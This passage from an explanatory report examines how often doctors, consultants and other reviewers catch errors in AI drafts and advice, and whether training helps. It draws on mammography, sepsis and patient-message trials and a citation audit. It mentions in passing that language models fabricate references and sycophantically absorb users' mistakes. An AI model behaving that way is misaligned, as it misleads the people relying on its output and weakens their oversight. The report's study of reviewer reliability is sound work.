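Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and some of the ways they differ from office work favour reviewers. People searching pictures in the laboratory are often told after each one whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes the prevalence effect larger, probably because people come to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In studies of road hazards and of blood cells, the effect appeared with feedback and largely disappeared without it. Reviewers of AI output rarely get immediate feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their thresholds rise. But reviewers who never hear about the errors they missed also have no way to discover that the AI has got worse.

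Incentives also affect how well people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. Even so, a target's frequency affected their searches more than its value did. This is a problem for work in which errors are rare and disastrous, because a rational reviewer would give more weight to the stakes than to the rarity.

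Some misses are just slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers can get into the habit of pressing "absent" and respond before they have finished looking. People caught many of these mistakes when psychologists let them correct their last answer. A reviewer who approves drafts with a single click could make the same kind of slip, and a firm could prevent some of these slips by changing the software. Other remedies have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

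This argument also depends on errors being rarer than they are in current AI output. Most of the low-prevalence experiments in Caruso and colleagues' analysis used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of searches. In the Davis pilot, physicians found omissions in nearly a fifth of the notes they rated. Reviewers who see an error every few drafts have little reason to stop expecting them. The argument gets stronger as AI improves, but there are also fewer errors to miss.

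However, a reviewer looks for many kinds of error, and each kind is rarer than errors in general. Mitroff and Biggs make this point about mammograms, of which about 0.5% show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it. A reviewer might find a wrong date every day and an invented court case once a year. Finding the wrong dates will keep the reviewer alert to dates, but may do little to help them catch invented cases.

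Imperfect review can still be useful. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people found 70% of the tools even when only 1% of pictures contained one. A reviewer who did as well with AI drafts would cut an error rate of 1% to 0.3%, a large improvement, though not enough if someone has promised that no errors will get through. People also deal with situations that no designer foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, even though few of their solutions would succeed without it. A reviewer who departs from the checklist because a client's request seems strange may miss a listed item but catch an error that nobody thought to list.

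Some people are also more reliable than others. As its title suggests, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* links success at finding rare targets to measurable differences between people. If the same is true of finding errors in documents, evidence that the average reviewer is unreliable is also a reason to pay more for an unusually good one, as long as employers can identify one.

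## How many subtle machine errors people catch

Studies of people searching for tools in luggage or cancers in X-ray images are only indirect evidence of how people review AI output. Researchers have also tested reviewers directly, by giving them AI drafts or advice with known errors and counting how many they corrected. Across these tests, reviewers corrected from about 20% to nearly 90% of the errors. Many of the tests come from medicine, where experts can agree on the right answer beforehand, so they are better evidence about doctors than about programmers or translators.

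### Replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained an error:

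- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. At that miss rate, 33 of the 50 faulty drafts in the earlier worked example would get through, instead of 15.

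Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. This is another reason an edit log, like the one Taylor and colleagues used, is poor evidence of how many errors reviewers find.

The physicians could have caught the ketoacidosis without consulting another document. Medical Economics reports that the child had textbook signs of it, but only five of the 20 physicians noticed that the draft had overlooked them. With so few physicians, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. The study had no physicians answer the same messages without a draft, so we can't tell how many would have recognised the condition on their own.

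Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, but that seems doubtful as the main explanation. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and psychologists usually find this decline in attention, called a vigilance decrement, in sessions longer than 18 messages would take. The physicians may instead have trusted such tools from the start. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

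### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues ran a similar test with breast X-rays, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced these ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

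| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over the last 40 images | Minimum sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 0.0 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 0.2 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 0.8 |

The last two columns are estimates from the published rates. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 ratings right, or 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse, and the very experienced group did only slightly better.

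In the sensitivity figures, abandoning a right suggestion counts as a false alarm and correcting a wrong one counts as a catch. The inexperienced radiologists abandoned 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones, so their corrections show no ability to tell the two apart. They may have done better than this suggests, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then picked another wrong rating got no credit. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions while abandoning slightly fewer right ones, so their advantage came from better judgement and not just from a greater willingness to overrule the machine.

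Sánchez warns against applying these figures to ordinary screening, because an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings. The fall from about 80% to 20% also overstates the harm, because it compares results under wrong suggestions with results under right ones, which presumably helped, rather than with those of radiologists working alone.

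### Cancers the AI did not flag

Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues compared how well readers assessed mammograms with and without AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the cases again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and flagged something harmless in another 14.

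For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Lack of knowledge can't explain the fall, because the readers had found most of these cancers without AI. With AI, they looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time at each, but these changes seem too small to account for the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

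False flags did much less harm. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that the AI had flagged, up from 21% without AI. In one of these cases, the AI had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in this case without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Unlike a missing flag, a false flag gives the reader a specific area to examine and rule out.

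The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers and all of them worked without AI first. Screening can also improve overall even if radiologists catch few of the AI's misses. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload fell by 44%. AI apparently helped the radiologists find more cancers than they missed by relying on it, although we can't tell from the trial's results how many of the AI's misses they caught.

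### Treatment advice

Advice about treatment is harder to check than a mark on an image. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. They also received AI advice, some of it written to steer them towards a harmful choice. The physicians made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the cases with manipulated advice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

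The catch rate here depends heavily on what counts as a catch. The physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, but fewer than 1% of them realised that something was wrong with the AI. A physician can protect one patient by rejecting a piece of advice on its merits, but someone must also notice and report that the system is unreliable to protect the next patient. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and advice designed to mislead may be more persuasive than an accidental error.

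Physicians coped better with a system whose frequent errors were unintentional. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians complex cases to treat. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand.

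Always following the AI would have produced the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The physicians who saw its recommendations in their simplest form chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Even if they accepted every good recommendation, they must have replaced at least 36% of the others with an optimal treatment, because

minimum share corrected = (56.3 − 31.8) ÷ (100 − 31.8) = 36%

The physicians may also have done better than they would have alone. Each handled one randomly chosen case without advice, and Sivaraman and colleagues report that 47.1% of those decisions were optimal. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 53.1%, so the benefit over working alone is less certain than the benefit over obeying the AI. A poor recommendation might still help if it makes a physician think about why it is wrong. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and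 colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI.

Dangerous errors may be easier to notice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 physicians in a simulated intensive care unit, about half of them with less than five years' experience. Most promptly rejected the AI's unsafe recommendations, and many asked a senior colleague for help. They also paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations than to the others. These physicians could consult other people, unlike someone filling in an online questionnaire. About a fifth had some experience of AI research, which may have made them more sceptical than most.

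Physicians can also reject correct advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it evidently failed to use much of what it got right. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

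### Notes from speech recognition

The strongest evidence that human review works comes from clinical notes produced by speech-recognition software, an older kind of machine output. In a study cited by O'Kane and colleagues, review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of about 88% is far larger than those in the tests of AI drafts and advice.

The errors in these notes were probably easier to catch for two reasons. When speech recognition software gets a word wrong, the sentence often makes no sense, whereas an AI scribe writes fluent sentences even when they are wrong. Significant errors were also so common that reviewers had good reason to expect them. The result is therefore good evidence that people can clean up poor transcripts, but weaker evidence that they can find a rare, plausible mistake. The 7.8% that remained after review would still be a serious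 problem in a large hospital.

### Errors that reach readers

Outside experiments, researchers can usually count only the errors that nobody caught. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on an audit that *The Lancet* published in 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They classed a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, about one paper in 880.

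In 2023 there were about four fabricated references for every 10,000 papers. The rate began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz and his colleagues suspect AI writing tools. They attribute the late start of the rise to the 100 to 200 days that a paper usually spends between submission and publication. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so this explains only part of the delay. Researchers may also have taken time to adopt the tools. Topaz and his colleagues don't rule out other causes, including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers.

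These figures can't provide a catch rate, because

escaped errors = errors before review × (1 − catch rate)

and the audit measured only the left side. If authors submit 63 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and journals catch 10% of them, about 57 escape. If authors submit 569 and journals catch 90%, about 57 escape as well. The rise since 2023 is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could come from more fabricated references or from less careful checking. To separate the two, someone would have to audit manuscripts as the journals received them, including those they later rejected.

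The audit can also miscount the errors that escaped. It would miss a real paper that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, like some of the sources in the PwC reports. It might count a genuine but obscure work as fabricated if none of the databases listed it. Such false positives may explain some of the four per 10,000 in 2023, though probably not the increase.

Looking up a title is easy, but few people have a reason to do it for every reference. The papers in the audit averaged about 39 references. At the rate for early 2026, someone checking published references at random would have to look up about 6,900 to find one fabrication, which would take about 58 hours at 30 seconds each. Many of the fabrications also had real researchers' names and plausible dates, so they looked right. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched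 the paper's narrow surgical subject. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Courts have an advantage over journals in finding errors because the opposing side in a case wants to find mistakes, such as the invented citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. A count of filings with invented cases may therefore include a larger share of the errors missed in review than a count of corrected papers does. It wouldn't give a catch rate either, because it would omit the invented cases that law firms removed before filing.

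Asking reviewers to report errors leaves out a different group, the errors they don't notice. The physicians who rated notes for Taylor and colleagues reported omissions in 18% of the notes. If they noticed omissions in only half of the notes that had them, the true share would be 36%.

People can detect some failures only by adding up many cases. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, sepsis-warning software that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had recognised during routine use how poorly it performed. A doctor who sees one alert at a time might correctly dismiss several in a week without learning that about seven in eight are false.

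### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests that allow at least a rough estimate of how many errors people put right.

| Task | Reviewers | How often the machine was wrong | Circumstances | Errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Asked to review and edit each draft | About 33% |
| Mammogram ratings | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | First ten suggestions all correct | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
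| Cancers the AI missed | 10 screening readers | 14 missed cancers and 14 false flags in 60 cases | Same readers caught 71% without AI | 39% |
| Steered advice in neurocritical care | 225 physicians | Every targeted decision | Two physicians detected the manipulation | About 51% avoided harm |
| Sepsis treatment | 228 physicians, in three groups | 68% of recommendations not optimal | Complex cases; 47% optimal without AI | At least 36% |
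| Speech-recognised notes | Human reviewers | 63.6% before review | Notes treated as drafts to correct | About 88% |

The tests differ in so many ways that the table can't show which difference matters most, so comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The tests are also artificial. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on AI advice, used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish it. It acknowledges that an online test can't fully reproduce the risk of a real decision or doctors' conversations about a patient. Reviewers might be more careful when their decisions have real consequences, or less careful when the waiting room is full.

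Expertise has the best support of this kind. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong ratings as inexperienced ones, and Liu and colleagues also report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But the very experienced group contained only five radiologists, and even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. Experience with a particular system may not solve the problem either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

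A reviewer's unaided ability sets a rough limit on what review can achieve. Critical care physicians working alone chose the best sepsis treatment less than half the time, so they can't be expected to correct nearly every poor recommendation. The screening readers could find 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it, so deferring to the AI made them miss nearly half of the ones they could have found. The business consultants whose results Lijo reanalysed also did worse with GPT-4 than without it. A firm that measures only how many AI errors its staff catch can't tell whether they need to know more or defer less to the AI.

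People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent. Reviewers of human work also miss many errors, as the 2008 test of journal reviewers showed. The low catch rates for AI output may therefore reflect how people treat any work that looks confident and competent.

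The effect of a warning is harder to judge. Telling reviewers that many drafts are faulty should make them readier to flag errors, and so catch more. The physicians who answered patients' messages knew they were supposed to review and edit the drafts, but that general instruction evidently wasn't enough. In another trial, physicians who had completed a course on AI still reasoned less accurately when the advice was wrong. A more specific warning, such as the share of drafts that contain an omission, might help more, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

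In nearly every test, the machine was wrong far more often than a firm would tolerate. Reviewers caught the largest share of errors in the speech-recognised notes, which also had one of the highest error rates. The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, predicts this result, but the kind of error may explain it equally well. If rarity does lower catch rates, reviewers in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, will catch an even smaller share than these experiments suggest.

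Time probably matters too, although none of these results isolates its effect. In Dratsch's experiment, both inexperienced and experienced radiologists read faster as they went on. The NHS readers typically spent 25 to 34 seconds on a case, taking longer when the AI had marked more areas. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI scribe's draft. If a reviewer searches steadily, as Lijo assumes, one who catches a third of errors would need about four times as long to catch 80%. This estimate is too optimistic if the reviewer has already decided to trust the draft.

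Omissions seem especially easy to miss. The screening readers resisted the AI's false flags but went along with it when it failed to flag something, and most of the primary care physicians accepted replies that left out urgent advice. However, at least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed a visible error, the typo in the medicine's name. Reviewers can miss such errors if they read for the general sense and don't check each detail.

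Having the source at hand helps only if the reviewer uses it. The physicians had the patient's message in front of them, and the screening readers had the whole image. The effort of comparing the output with the source may matter more. Liu and colleagues report that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most with tasks such as screening because a doctor can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a programmer who can run a test, or an analyst who can open the company's accounts at the right page, should catch more errors than these doctors did, while a translator's client who reads only one of the two languages should catch fewer.

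## Whether training raises catch rates

If a short course could teach people to catch most errors in AI output, good reviewers would not stay scarce for long. Whether a course can do this depends on what it teaches. Many courses explain how language models produce text, why they make things up, and how to write better prompts. Other training gives people practice at finding known errors, followed by feedback on what they missed. Most trials that used AI output have tested courses about AI, while most of the evidence on practice comes from other kinds of work.

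### Courses about AI

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test how physicians respond to wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

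Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

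These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group came with sound advice. Physicians in that group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy by about 29 percentage points, even after 20 hours of training.

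The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. To find out, researchers would need to give sound or flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians, and then calculate

effect of training = loss from flawed advice without training − loss from flawed advice with training

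Testing whether training reduces the loss takes a much larger experiment than detecting the loss itself, because it means comparing two uncertain estimates, one with training and one without. If training halved a loss of 14 points, detecting that reduction as reliably as Qazi and colleagues detected the loss would take about 16 times as many physicians, or roughly 700. A later trial by the same group tested a nudge instead of a course, and all 72 of its physicians had also had AI training.

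An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the consultant study that Lijo reanalysed, did compare trained people with untrained ones, and the trained ones did worse. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes how 758 junior consultants each took on one of two kinds of task. About half had to decide which of a fictional clothing company's three brands deserved investment, a problem designed to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes included details that changed the answer.

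Some of the consultants with GPT-4 first received about 30 minutes of training. They learned good ways to use the tool, saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such problems. They then tried it on a task they had just completed by themselves.

| Consultants | Right answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 min |
| GPT-4 without training | 70.6% | 31 min |
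| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 min |

The gap of about 11 points between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, since the true effect of the training could plausibly be anything from a loss of 22 points to a gain of one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the training did harm, but strong evidence that half an hour of instruction and a warning didn't solve the problem. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the consultants' results counted towards their bonuses. Many of them told the researchers they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing.

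Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Results from the other kind of task, inventing and marketing a new shoe, fit this explanation. On this task, which GPT-4 did well, consultants' work was rated 1.31 points higher on a ten-point scale with GPT-4 alone than without AI, and 1.48 points higher with GPT-4 and training. The training may have made people readier to use whatever GPT-4 gave them, which helps when the output is good and hurts when it isn't. In signal detection terms, they would have raised their threshold for rejecting an answer without getting better at recognising a bad one.

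A course can improve overall accuracy while lowering the catch rate, so an employer who measured only accuracy could recommend a course that leaves more AI errors uncorrected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent evidence that AI may help physicians more when they also receive AI-literacy training. But suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases, and a course raises the share of right answers that people accept from 85% to 95% but lowers the share of wrong answers they correct from 50% to 30%. If everyone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 88.5%, while the share of AI errors left uncorrected rises from 50% to 70%.

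### Courses that include some practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned facts about AI and discussed common problems in its output. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

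The trained pupils rejected 48.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 33.3% for the others. They also rejected slightly more of the good ones, 25.6% compared with 20.8%. If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a catch and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 for the trained pupils and 0.4 for the others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the workshop may only have made the pupils more critical of every prompt.

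Their behaviour after receiving an answer is better evidence of skill. Trained pupils who had used a poor prompt asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others, and they judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They had practised on other subjects, so they had probably learned a general habit and not just the answers to particular questions.

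The school assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of choosing pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended it were absent for the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Clerc and colleagues also left out checking facts against outside sources, which is much of a reviewer's job. They cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance.

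How pupils rated their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not reliably predict how they behaved. A firm that evaluates a course by asking employees whether they now feel able to spot errors may therefore learn very little about whether the course worked.

Medical students seem to have similar trouble judging how AI affects them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Afterward, 65 rankings were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Students in both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students were supposed to attend the lecture,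 so the results don't show how much it helped.

A trial described in *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* is closer to ordinary review. Waldock and colleagues found that medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even with specific training. That figure is hard to interpret without the catch rate and false alarm rate, but it gives little reason to think the training made the students reliable reviewers.

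Training can also stop people from introducing errors. Language models are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who worked through a ranking problem with a chatbot. When people made mistakes during the conversation, the chatbot incorporated those mistakes into its advice, and both the advice and people's final answers got worse.

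Training in AI literacy and prompting improved the chatbot's advice by making it less likely to copy people's wrong rankings directly, but mistakes still spread through the conversation. A reviewer who suspects a figure should therefore avoid telling the AI what answer to expect, because its agreement might then not be evidence that the answer is right. This habit is easy to teach and makes the AI's second opinion more useful, but it doesn't improve the reviewer's own ability to find errors.

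### Practice with known errors

Warnings might fail because people need to experience an error before they take the possibility seriously. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automatic system raised alarms when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some people experienced the system failing to raise alarms, while the others only heard that it might fail.

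The people who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the machine gave no warning). They still relied on the system's diagnoses as much as the others did, and made no fewer commission errors (following a wrong recommendation). They had learned that the alarms could fail but apparently didn't extend the lesson to the rest of the system.

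People can learn to distrust diagnoses as well. In another experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, those who experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its recommendations. This made them less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, though they might still do so. Together, the two experiments suggest that people become more careful about the kind of failure they have experienced. A trainee who practises only on clinical notes with missing information may get better at noticing omissions but still accept a wrong dose.

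A few failures may be enough to change people's behaviour. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. A trainer may therefore be able to offset a long run of sound drafts with relatively few faulty ones. How long the effect lasts is a separate question.

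These results can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. But training can reduce a bias without preventing it. Ordinary practice also differs from practice with known errors, because it mostly confirms that the machine is right. In an experiment with data-science problems, workers who had used ChatGPT hadn't learned where it fails, and were afterwards more overconfident about its abilities than workers who hadn't used it.

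### What feedback adds

Reviewers may need someone to tell them when they are wrong, since they usually don't find out when they miss an error. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) measured the effect of such feedback. Participants repeatedly saw two texts, one written by a person and one by an AI system, and had to say which was which. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't and the 50% expected from guessing.

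Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong. They had probably settled on a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like, and nothing in the experiment corrected it. Nobody in the group with feedback was consistently wrong, presumably because people gave up such ideas early. An experienced reviewer who never receives feedback could likewise confidently look for the wrong signs.

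This experiment also avoids a problem that affects most tests of training. Participants always had to choose between two texts, so they couldn't improve their score just by flagging more of them. The gain must therefore come from a better ability to tell the texts apart. For a choice between two items,

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

which gives about 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it. If training improved the sensitivity of the reviewer in the earlier worked example by the same amount, the reviewer's catch rate would rise from 70% to about 81% at the same false alarm rate. Among 1,000 drafts, that would mean catching five or six more of the 50 errors.

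The calculation shows what a gain of this size would be worth, but not that training reviewers would produce it. Telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text is different from finding an error in it, since AI text can be accurate. Without feedback, the participants performed close to chance, so they had more obvious mistakes to correct than an experienced reviewer would.

Training for journal reviewers is closer to the real task. Sara Schroter and her colleagues first reported a randomised trial of such training in 2004, in which 607 reviewers found an average of 27% of the errors planted in medical papers. Some attended a workshop, some worked through a self-taught package, and the rest received no training. The trained reviewers found somewhat more errors soon afterwards, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. They also became more likely to recommend rejecting a paper, so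 part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to criticise.

Airport screeners and doctors who read mammograms can practise much more intensively. A computer can show a screener a series of X-rayed bags and reveal immediately after each one whether it contained a weapon. Mammogram readers can work through sets of old cases with known outcomes. Employers could build similar exercises from AI drafts, but these would probably work better for familiar kinds of error than for new ones.

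### What an effective programme would need

The trials used very different methods, but a comparison helps to show what a training programme for reviewers should include.

| Training | Task in the test | When people took the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of instruction for consultants | Business problem that misled GPT-4 | Soon after training | 60% correct, against 70.6% without training |
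| Two-hour workshop for pupils | Science problems with a chatbot | Two days later | More follow-up questions and more accurate judgements |
| Experience of missed alarms | Simulated industrial process | After training | Fewer omission errors, no change in commission errors |
| Feedback on guesses about authorship | Telling AI text from human text | During training | 65.1% correct, against 55.4% without feedback |
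| Workshop or self-study for journal reviewers | Medical papers with planted errors | Soon after training and six months later | Small gain that had faded by six months |

In this table, only the consultants and the pupils worked with AI answers that might be wrong. They therefore provide direct evidence that a short warning is inadequate, and the losses among the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study support this conclusion. The case for practice with known errors relies mostly on analogy with industrial operators and journal reviewers. The French workshop did give pupils practice in judging AI answers, but it also taught them how AI works, so we can't tell which part helped.

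A practice set should contain many more errors than ordinary work does. If half of the drafts contain an error, a trainee sees 50 errors in 100 drafts. At an error rate of 5%, seeing as many would take 1,000 drafts. But trainees who get used to frequent errors may again require stronger evidence before flagging one when they return to work where errors are rare. Employers can test for this by ending the course with a second set that has a realistic error rate. Some also plant errors in daily work.

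Feedback is useful only if the trainer knows the right answer. Two students who checked the same AI outputs on equity research disagreed about how many were fully correct. If the more lenient student had written the answer key, a trainee who agreed with the stricter one would have lost marks for many flags that may well have been right. Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the trainer knows where they are. The draft may still contain other errors, so an expert should recheck any flag that the key counts as false.

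Reviewers probably need separate examples for each kind of error, since the lesson about alarms carried over so little to diagnoses. General habits may carry over better, as the pupils' follow-up questions did. A reviewer who learns to open every cited page can do so for a legal brief or a medical report, but still needs knowledge of the field to judge whether the page supports the claim. Examples will also go out of date as AI systems change, so a trainee who has practised only on an old model's mistakes may look for errors that its successor no longer makes.

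Training saves time overall only if the gain lasts long enough. Suppose a 20-hour course raises a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 81%, the error rate is 5%, and each error caught saves 590 minutes of later work, as in Lijo's example. The time saved then matches the time spent on the course after about 370 drafts, or less than four weeks at 20 drafts a day. Even if the gain faded within six months, the course could still be worthwhile for this reviewer, who would only need to repeat it. Someone who checks three drafts a week would need more than two years to recover the time, and the skill might have faded long before then.

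## Planted errors and tracked catch rates

A firm that trains its reviewers needs to know whether they miss fewer errors afterwards, but ordinary work reveals only the errors they find. If the firm plants known errors, it can count how many of those they miss. Airports have tested their security staff this way for about 25 years, so much of the evidence on planting comes from airports.

### How airports test their screeners

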